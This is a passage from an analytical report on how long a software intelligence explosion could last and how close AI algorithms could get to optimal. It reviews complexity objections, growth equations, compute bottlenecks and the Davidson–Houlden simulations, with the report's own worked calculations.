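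Yampolskiy lists the theorems among the obstacles to a universal search for better minds, because such a search would have no information to narrow down the possibilities. Schmidhuber answers that the theorems apply only when problems are drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set. Real tasks are not drawn this way. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a method that uses this fact beats one that doesn't.

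Schmidhuber is right that the theorems don't rule out a best algorithm for real tasks, since they rule one out only when no particular tasks are specified. Any definition of an optimal algorithm therefore has to specify the tasks and how heavily each one counts, because changing the weights can change which algorithm is best.

The tasks also need clear criteria for success. Hutter writes that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. Much of what people want from a general AI is poorly specified, such as good legal advice or a promising research idea, and $C^*$ has no value for such a task until someone decides how to score it.

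### The complexity objection

Even the best possible algorithm may not be very good. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Every known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. If the time doubles with each extra city, a computer a million times more powerful can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

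Deciding whether any trip is shorter than a given length is an "NP-complete" problem. Answers to such problems are quick to check, where "quick" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A quick method for solving one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for solving every problem whose answers are quick to check. This would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

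The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that AI could far surpass human intelligence if people create it by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve to produce more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) objects in the full title of *Theorem (informal statement)* that there are no such methods unless P = NP. If he is right, Chalmers's argument depends on P = NP, which most experts don't believe.

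Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reply that an AI could vastly outperform humans without solving NP-complete problems quickly. Humans can't solve them quickly either, yet some people do far better science than others. P ≠ NP therefore wouldn't keep AI near the human level, though it remains open whether any particular way of building AI is extendible.

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes each premise of the objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The theorems concern exact answers to the worst cases of fully general problems, and most users need less than that. Researchers have solved particular travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also extremely hard in the formal sense, yet AI surpassed humans at both long ago.

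Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. Based on 2016 ratings, the best chess program would be expected to win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches. Similar advantages can add up over a long series of decisions in business or research.

In another version of the objection, the writer Ramez Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could make an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

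Gwern has the better of the argument about what AI could achieve, but the objection has an unexpected consequence for the optimality test.

If a task is hard for every algorithm, $C^*$ is high, and a system that uses a lot of compute may still be close to optimal. Complexity limits therefore make the test easier to pass, but also make a pass less impressive. Accepting approximate answers has the opposite effect. Finding a tour within 0.05% of the shortest is a different task from finding the shortest and has a much lower $C^*$, so the required level of performance can change the gap by many orders of magnitude.

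### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence itself is bounded. He uses a formal measure to score an agent between 0 and 1 by its expected performance across all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that makes the best possible decisions given unlimited compute. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents can get ever closer to its score.

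Games illustrate such a limit. In tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy to learn, and nobody can improve on it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end is infeasible, so programs can only approach it. Hutter adds that the choice of scale can create an apparent explosion. If a chess program's score *I* rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, even though the program's play is the same on either scale.

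A bound on intelligence wouldn't settle the optimality test, because AIXI is optimal when compute is ignored. AIXI gives the highest attainable score, while the test needs the least compute for a given score. The bound also doesn't show how far intelligence could rise above the human level. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top, but says he can't rule it out.

Hutter also finds it implausible that intelligence could explode on a fixed amount of compute, even with better algorithms. This directly challenges the idea of a software intelligence explosion, but he gives little argument for it beyond his picture of a virtual society that changes much as ours does. Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. If two programs behave identically and one is faster, Hutter questions whether the faster one is more intelligent, and the optimality test measures this kind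 of gain. But compute saved on one task can be used for harder ones, and Hutter accepts that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

Yampolskiy goes further with his "RSI Convergence Theory", suggesting that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, a practical relative of AIXI. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, several systems will eventually reach it and then shrink their code to gain speed, until each arrives at the smallest program with that level of ability. He calls this a theorem in one section heading, but elsewhere describes it as an intuition and gives no proof. He says it would fail if intelligence is unbounded, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

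Being short is weak evidence that a program is fast. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game is very short but would never finish choosing its first move. Hutter proved that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that provably compute it, but only if one ignores a finite number of computation steps, which could be the 10³⁰⁹ mentioned earlier. With finite computing time, longer code often runs faster because it can store results or treat common cases separately.

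Reaching the same level of performance doesn't require the same design either. Hutter notes that even tic-tac-toe has many optimal strategies. Ord leaves open whether all explosions would stop at the same level of intelligence. Two AIs that both pass the optimality test must use similar amounts of compute on the chosen tasks but could otherwise have little in common.

### Why near-optimality is hard to prove

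Showing that a program is near-optimal requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm could do the job with much less computation. Sorting is one of the few problems for which mathematicians have a good lower bound.

Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings. A list of *n* items has *n*! possible orderings (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), so in the worst case the program needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, or about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces and then combines them, needs at most 18.95 million. This is 2.5% above the lower bound, an optimality gap of about 0.01.

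Merge sort is near-optimal among methods that compare items, but as Gwern notes, methods such as counting sort are faster when the items are of a known kind. For example, to sort a million people by age in years, a program can go through the list once and count how many people there are of each age, which is faster than comparing people with one another.

Mathematicians don't know the fastest possible algorithm for matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the compute in modern AI. The schoolbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to split each matrix into four blocks and multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 other researchers had lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, but nobody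 knows where between 2 and 2.37 the minimum lies.

Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 2 × 10¹² steps with the schoolbook method, and writing down the answer takes at least 10⁸. The schoolbook method could therefore be anywhere from almost optimal to 4.3 orders of magnitude slower than optimal. Methods with lower exponents don't narrow this range much, because they have huge constant factors. Hutter wrote in 2002 that even the method with exponent 2.81 was slower than the schoolbook method at every practical size.

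We are much further from a useful lower bound for general intelligence than for matrix multiplication. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and Yampolskiy accepts that software designed for a specific goal avoids the problem. But he points out that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level.

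A superhuman AI mathematician might prove lower bounds that people can't, and could perhaps prove that parts of its own software are near-optimal. Without such proofs, a claim that an AI's algorithms are nearly optimal for general tasks has to rest on estimates, such as comparisons with the human brain.

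## What growth equations say about duration

How long an intelligence explosion lasts depends largely on whether each round of AI research produces larger or smaller gains than the one before. Better AI can do more research on AI, and computer scientists were writing growth equations for this feedback by 1985. Economists have taken up the subject more recently.

### The debate about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the feedback from self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if it is above 1. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent factor would be for an AI that works on improving its own thinking.

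It could be below 1. For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so *w* units of work might improve an AI by only log *w*. An AI that invests 1,000 units would then get back 6.908 units. Reinvesting these raises the total return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

The factor could also be slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him on the subject in 2008, though he says Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary. On this view, any one AI is small compared with an economy of seven billion people, so most improvements to an AI come from outside it. Growth then speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work. It could still become fast, since Hanson predicted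 in 1998 that the world economy would eventually double every one to twelve months.

Yudkowsky defended a factor far above 1. He argued that past growth is a poor guide because people have never been able to use its proceeds to build themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use them to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He added that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't become exponentially harder.

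Both arguments extrapolate from cases without recursive self-improvement. The economy has never contained an agent that redesigns its own mind, and evolution was not an intelligence improving itself.

The reactor comparison also shows that duration depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on the multiplication factor. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a factor of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes because 0.6% of them emerged only after a delay. With the same factor and no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the length of a generation.

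In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question of returns as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is useful for organising the disagreement, but settling it requires working out how recalcitrance changes.

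### From ideas to a power law

Most recent models start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The positive number *β* represents ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential.

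AI researchers change this because their number depends on *A*. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can, and that a fixed stock of chips, *Z*, runs all the AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *L* = *ZA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta Z^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta} = kA^{m}$$

where *m* = 1 + *λ* − *β* and *k* = *δZ*^*λ*. Growth is slower than exponential if *m* is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and faster than exponential if it is above 1. (Ord calls this exponent *r*, but it is not the same as the returns to software research.)

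In this notation the returns to software research are *r* = *λ*/*β*, so *m* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that *r* could be above 1, which would let feedback overcome diminishing returns. But *r* alone doesn't determine how long the explosion takes. If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, then *r* is 1.5 and *m* is 1.2. Halving *λ* and *β* leaves *r* at 1.5 but lowers *m* to 1.1, which makes the explosion about half as fast.

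The time needed to raise efficiency from 1 to any level $A'$ is

$$t = \int_{1}^{A'} \frac{dA}{kA^{m}}$$

The table uses *k* = 1 per year, so efficiency initially grows about 2.7-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Davidson and colleagues assume.

| Exponent *m* | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a 100,000-fold gain | Years to a ten-billionfold gain | Years until efficiency becomes infinite |
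|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 45 | 495 | Never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 23 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |

A small difference in *m* barely affects how long the first tenfold gain takes, but it can change the time to a ten-billionfold gain from about 23 years to either about 5 years or nearly 500. We can therefore learn little about the total duration from early data.

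The table also shows how much the duration depends on when the clock starts. With *m* = 1.2, the first five orders of magnitude take four and a half years and the next five take less than six months, so the explosion meets a one-year limit if the clock starts after the first five but not if it starts at the beginning. To finish all ten within a year, it would need an *m* of about 2, or a higher *k*, which more chips could provide.

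When *m* is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which efficiency passes every finite level. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that if capability always grows at least as fast as *kA*ᵐ with *m* above 1, it reaches infinity by this date. The paper proposes estimating the exponent from records of AI performance to test whether runaway growth is possible. Ord objects that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule this out unless we already know the shape of the curve, because later growth can offset any slow or fast stretch.

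### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. If an equation has an asymptote at some date, it must stop describing reality before that date, though it may first fit well for many orders of magnitude.

In models of the form *kA*ᵐ, all growth that is faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of *A*, and that other equations behave differently. His example is

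$$\dot{A} = A\log A$$

This could describe *A* AI researchers whose individual productivity rises with the logarithm of *A*, perhaps because they learn a little from each other's work. The growth rate keeps rising, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

An explosion could be very short even under this equation, which has no asymptote. If the equation starts from *A* = *e* (about 2.7), efficiency initially grows at the same rate as in the table. It then multiplies by ten billion in 3.2 years, compared with 4.95 years for the power law with *m* = 1.2. The power law overtakes it only after about 64 orders of magnitude of growth, far beyond the 12 or so that Davidson and colleagues think are available.

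This is a reason not to define an intelligence explosion by its asymptote. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it that way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserving the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition they investigate.

### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. But someone has to design, train and test an improved AI before it can contribute. Ord therefore models the explosion as a series of steps, each with its own generation time.

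He proves that efficiency can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many steps and the gains add up to an infinite total. For their total to be finite, the generation times must approach zero quickly enough.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

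But if the generation time never falls below some minimum, however small, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, even if the gains grow enormously from one step to the next. If generation times shrink fast enough, however, even small and diminishing gains can produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions, within seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects these quick improvements to run out soon if nothing else changes.

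The table's figures change considerably if improvements arrive in steps of realistic length. If *m* is again 1.2 but improvements arrive only once every three months, each determined by the efficiency at the start of the quarter, a ten-billionfold gain takes about 7.75 years instead of 4.95. The smooth curve is too fast because, after a gain of a little over four orders of magnitude, efficiency rises tenfold within a single quarter. By then, the curve includes research done by AI systems before their training is finished.

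A very short time limit is even more demanding. Suppose the software has to become 12 orders of magnitude more efficient within 30 days. If a generation takes a week, there are about four generations, and each has to make the software a thousand times more efficient. If a generation takes a day, each has to improve efficiency 2.5-fold. If it takes an hour, an improvement of about 4% is enough, but the AI has to find one every hour, 720 times in a row, using only changes it can make and test within the hour.

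The case for an explosion lasting days therefore depends on whether quick changes to an AI can keep producing large gains. If they can't, raising *m* doesn't help much. If the limit is several years, monthly or quarterly generations leave room for dozens of improvements, so *m* matters more.

### What ends the fast phase

If there is a minimum generation time, growth stops accelerating well before the algorithms are optimal. Ord describes an explosion with several phases:

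1. People do nearly all the research, and efficiency grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves efficiency by the same percentage, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Improvements get smaller as efficiency approaches its highest level, and growth levels off.

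In this account, the third phase could take up most of the explosion. If each generation doubles efficiency, an improvement of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 40 generations. The third phase would then last up to 40 months if the minimum generation time is one month, or up to 40 weeks if it is one week. Measuring the explosion only until growth stops accelerating would leave this phase out, even though it may contain most of the improvement.

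The final phase might come because efficiency can't improve any further or, as Ord suggests, because the system has become so large or complicated that further work on it is no longer worthwhile. Jones's equation leaves out both possibilities because its diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it, so modelling them requires an explicit ceiling.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The power law assumes that adding AI researchers is enough to speed up research. But machine learning research relies on experiments, which need compute. If AI companies have millions of automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

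How much a lack of compute slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, *σ*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use *σ*% more compute per worker. When *σ* is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a given amount of compute limits research output even with infinitely many researchers.

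Epoch raised this objection in a blog post, using an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that if labour and compute have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 means algorithms could never improve more than about six times as fast as they do now. With an elasticity of 0.83, the limit is about 32 times.

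A limit on speed also sets a minimum duration. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, 12 orders of magnitude take about 25 years. They would take at least four years at six times that speed and at least nine months at 32 times. Both durations would be longer in practice because ideas get harder to find.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

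Davidson's most direct answer is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. A sceptic could respond that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

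He concludes that an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, and that within this range compute would matter little in the early stages of an explosion. This seems a little optimistic, because in his formula a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1, but only about tenfold if it is 0.83. The results also depend on his assumption that compute and labour have equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.83, the maximum speed-up is about 6-fold if compute has a weight of 70%, and about 400-fold if it has a weight of 30%.

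A few months after Davidson's reply, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

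They then replaced compute with the number of experiments that a company could run near the size of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The two estimates differ because compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while each near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

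If the first estimate is right, an explosion requires *λ* to be greater than *β*, as in the simple power law. If the second is right, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

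Davidson's point about the past decade is evidence against the second estimate, but it doesn't show that the first is right. Much may depend on whether AI can learn to predict the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones. If it can, the number of useful experiments grows even without more chips.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without extra hardware. That threshold, like Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude in a year, is much easier to meet than both tests together.

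### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The power law also assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

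In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of this work a given amount of compute can produce. The tasks are complements, so those that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. With his value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, an AI that can do half of them could speed up research at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

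An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. AI never has to do every task, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. Using historical trends, Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated cases, with efficiency usually the tighter constraint. But he leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so the true chance may well be lower.

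### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close current AI is to self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is a product of three responses:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the first response 1. They estimate the third response at 6.5 from the historical relationship between training compute and the index. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by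 more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that their productivity had increased fourfold, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

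They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over two years may understate the current figure. Chan and colleagues likewise think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The calculation is very rough, and a different estimate of how quickly algorithms have been improving could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that overall efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below their estimate of 9%.

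Even if the product exceeds 1, it may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce a brief "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one to almost nothing but couldn't improve the other, overall efficiency would only double. Such a spurt could end within weeks and leave the algorithms almost as far from optimal as before.

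## Simulations in which software has a ceiling

Jones's equation with a ceiling added can predict both how fast an explosion moves and how close to optimal the algorithms end up. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates an explosion that slows as software approaches the best possible on a fixed stock of chips.

### How the model works

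The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more compute, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as it has in recent years.

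Research needs cognitive labour, which the AI supplies, and compute for experiments. The model adds the compute to Jones's equation:

$$\dot{S} = aR^{\lambda}S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = (bL)^{\alpha}(cC)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = dS$$

*S* is the level of software, *R* is the research input, *L* is the cognitive labour, *C* is the compute for experiments, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The exponents *λ* and *β* mean the same as before, and *α* is the weight of labour relative to compute. This form sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, the most favourable value in the range that Davidson considers likely.

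The returns to software research are now *r* = *αλ*/*β*. They are lower than *λ*/*β* because extra researchers achieve less without extra experiments. If we write *p* for *αλ*, each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

At the median values, *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 1.2, this factor is 0.966, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first.

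The simulations impose a ceiling by subtracting the same small amount from *r* with each doubling. The amount is chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling, where no further progress is possible.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
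| Effect of parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. A simple calculation with *λ* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5 gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold. The AI researchers Davidson and Houlden interviewed mostly gave similar or higher figures. The pair chose a median of 8 because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easiest improvements.

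Their median for *r* starts from Epoch's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for the progress they expect by 2030, which gives a median of 1.2.

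Most of these steps rest partly on judgement, and the last one assumes that *r* falls in a straight line towards a ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away, so a mistake about the ceiling would also affect the starting value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden estimate an *r* of 1 to 2 for improvements that only reduce the compute needed to run AI. This estimate is closer to what the optimality test measures.

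The distance to the ceiling is estimated from a comparison with the human brain and is singled out as especially uncertain. In the simulations, one order of magnitude counts as a year of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

### What the simulations predict

Davidson and Houlden ran the model repeatedly with values drawn from these ranges. They found about a 60% chance that the explosion produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 40% chance that it produces that much within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within a year and 10% within four months.

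"Years of progress" here means progress at the recent overall pace, from chips and software together. In the simulations, each accounts for half of that pace, so three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three before OpenAI's o3.

Six years of progress in this sense is a millionfold rise in effective compute. They also suggest that this could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

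Two variants of the model give similar answers for three years of progress. In the first, faster progress requires shorter training runs, so the company has to use some of its efficiency gains to train new systems more quickly. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises only from 17% to 19%. In the second, AI takes over research gradually over five years, and the chance rises to 32%. But this variant also uses a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling, which Davidson and Houlden think explains the difference.

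They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Their main conclusion is that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new kind of AI.

### One run followed to the end

The simulations' headline results are given in years of progress, so they don't show how close the software gets to its ceiling. The figures in this subsection are this report's own calculations, made using the simulations' published rule with every parameter at its median.

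Software had been doubling every three months by the paper's measure, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. The ceiling is 11 years of overall progress away. Software's four doublings a year supply half of recent progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight software doublings, and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. One of the paper's footnotes instead counts a year of progress as four doublings, which would put the ceiling only 44 doublings away. Even the most distant ceiling in the paper's range would then allow only eight years of progress, which contradicts the paper's 20% chance of ten years, so 88 fits its results better.

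With 88 doublings, the run goes as follows:

- Progress accelerates for a little under five months, until a doubling takes less than nine days. By then *r* has fallen to 1.
- After a year, software has doubled 35 times. This is 4.4 years of overall progress and 40% of the distance to the ceiling.
- After 29 months, a doubling again takes about three months, as it did before AI took over the research. Software has covered 56% of the distance, with about five orders of magnitude left.

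The explosion therefore lasts five months if it ends when progress stops accelerating, and 29 months if it ends when progress returns to its old pace. The software is still far from the ceiling at either endpoint.

The remaining improvements take far longer. Software covers half the distance to its ceiling in 19 months, three quarters in 83 years and 90% in more than 500,000 years. From the 75th doubling on, each doubling takes longer than all the earlier ones combined.

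The last two figures show how much the assumed fall in *r* slows the end of the run. They are not forecasts, since no company will keep the same chips for 83 years. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Version of the run | Distance covered in first year | Time to 50% | Time to 75% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median values, straight-line fall in *r* | 40% | 19 months | 83 years | Over 500,000 years |
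| Ceiling only 44 doublings away | 59% | 8 months | 3 years | About 100 years |
| *r* falls slowly at first, then faster | 52% | 11 months | 25 months | 9 years |
| *r* constant until the last order of magnitude | 100% | 9 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Straight-line fall, with chips growing 4.2-fold a year | 50% | 12 months | 5 years | 16 years |

In the third version, *r* is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. In the last version, the extra chips run more experiments and more AI researchers. Reaching 90% that way would need about five billion times as many chips, or correspondingly better chips.

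All five versions cover at least 40% of the distance to the ceiling in the first year, but the time to cover 90% ranges from ten months to over half a million years, depending on the shape of the slowdown. If *r* stays at 1.2 until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling, it reaches the ceiling in less than 11 months, and the explosion passes both tests with a one-year limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns might fall much sooner than they assume, or might barely change until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling.

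A larger initial speed-up shortens every stage by the same proportion, so the ending is still slow. Even with a speed-up of 32, the top of their range, software takes 21 years to cover three quarters of the distance. Higher returns make much more difference. If *r* starts at 3.6, software covers 90% of the distance in under three months and reaches the ceiling in about eight months, even with the straight-line fall. However, software would have to double about every 20 minutes at its fastest, and it is hard to see how anyone could train and test new systems at that pace.

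These distances differ slightly from the optimality gap. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is a limit on how much more capable AI could become with the same training compute, whereas the gap is how much less compute could give the same capability. They think there may be much less room to reduce compute in this way. For instance, nobody could train AGI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. An explosion that ends five orders of magnitude below their ceiling might therefore leave a smaller gap on a fixed set of tasks.

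### Whether an explosion would run to the limit

One argument for expecting near-optimal algorithms is that the explosion would continue past the human level until software reached its ceiling. If AI can do all AI research, it can keep looking for improvements as long as any exist, and each one makes it better at finding the next. The version of the run with constant *r* simulates this case.

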